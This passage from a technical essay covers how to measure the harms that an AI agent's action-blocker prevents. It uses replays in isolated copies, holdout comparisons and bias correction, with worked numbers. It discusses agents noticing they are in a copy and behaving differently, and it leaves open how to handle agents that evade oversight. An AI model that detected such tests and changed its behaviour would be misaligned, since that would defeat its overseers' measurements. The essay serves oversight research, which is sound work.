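Finally, the agent must not know about a change that the log doesn't reflect. In 400 matched tasks, the researchers compared agents whose prompt mentioned the blocker with agents that weren't told about it, using a blocker that ends the run. It stopped 181 runs among the agents that were told and 153 among those that weren't, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 12). Harm occurred in 10 runs in each group, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. The experiment tried only one wording, so the extra text could have changed the agents' behavior for reasons other than knowing about the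 blocker. Still, an operator whose live agents know about the blocker should keep that information in the replay. Agents in a service with no blocker might also propose different actions.

### What a copy leaves out

The copy must be cut off from outside systems and stripped of working passwords, or the replay could do the harm that the blocker prevented. This isolation also removes the people and services that many harms depend on.

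| Refused action | What a replay can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared directory | Which files disappear | Whether a colleague would have needed them |
| Change a setting on another company's server | What the agent requested | How the server would have responded |
| Send a password to an outside address | That the password left the system | Whether anybody would have used it, perhaps months later |

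Somebody has to judge the last column, and if a class of actions is never let through, no real outcome will ever correct those judgments. The total from an uncorrected harm model has the same weakness. Replay still leaves less to guess. After a deletion is replayed, only its consequences remain to be judged, and because the blocker kept the real directory from being deleted, the operator can check whether anybody opened it in the next 30 days. Replay helps less with a leaked password, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about the consequences.

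Agents may also notice that they are in a copy, for example because the clock is wrong or every outside service returns an error. They might then behave either more or less carefully than they would in the live system. This matters least when the refused action does all the damage by itself, since the agent proposed it before the copy existed. It matters more when the harm takes several further steps. Zhao and colleagues tested only agents that weren't trying to evade oversight, and left open how to bound the error for agents that recognize the copy.

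### Testing replay on milder actions

A holdout can show how far to trust replay. The operator saves the state before every flagged action and replays the actions that were let through as well as those that were blocked. Each action let through then has a real outcome and a replayed one to compare. The person grading the replay shouldn't know the real outcome or whether the action was let through.

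*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this for robots.

In that 2025 paper, a random subset of test environments gets both a real trial and a simulated one, and the differences between their results are used to correct the simulator's bias. Applied to a blocker, this method is the doubly robust estimator with the replayed outcome as the prediction $m$.

Suppose replay finds 90% of the real harms among the 5,000 borderline actions and wrongly reports harm for 1% of the harmless ones. It would count 495 harms instead of the true 500. In an average month, it would be wrong about roughly 5 of the 250 passed actions, and correcting the count by those differences, each weighted by 20, brings the estimate back to 500. The standard error falls from 97 to about 42. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes, also for robots, that extra simulations narrow the interval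 only down to a floor, which depends on how much real and simulated results differ. To get the standard error below 42, the service would need more accurate copies or more passed actions.

The same pairs can be used to estimate how often replay misses harm, but a precise estimate takes a long time. If replay reproduced all 25 of a month's harmful borderline actions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. If it reproduced all 300 in a year, that limit would fall to 1%.

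Even if replay agrees perfectly with the holdout on borderline actions, it may not be accurate for forbidden ones. Suppose replay finds every harm inside the company's own systems and misses every harm outside them. If 10% of the harms from borderline actions happen outside, the holdout shows a miss rate of 10%. If forbidden actions would cause 150 harms, 80% of them outside, replay finds only 30. Correcting for a 10% miss rate raises the estimate to 33, and the holdout data could not be used to detect that the true number is 150.

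The operator can reduce this risk by comparing replayed outcomes with real ones separately for each way that harm can happen. For example, agreement on mild actions that contact outside services is better evidence about forbidden actions of that kind than agreement on file deletions is. Every blocker also misses some dangerous actions. If the operator has a saved state from before one of these, replaying the action from that state tests whether the copy reproduces a severe harm that really happened. This adds no new harm, but there will be few such cases, and they will include only those that somebody noticed.

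Until replay has passed tests like these, the monthly report should give both the range of 0 to 200 and replay's count for the forbidden class. Adding that count to the weighted total would hide which part of the total came from real outcomes.
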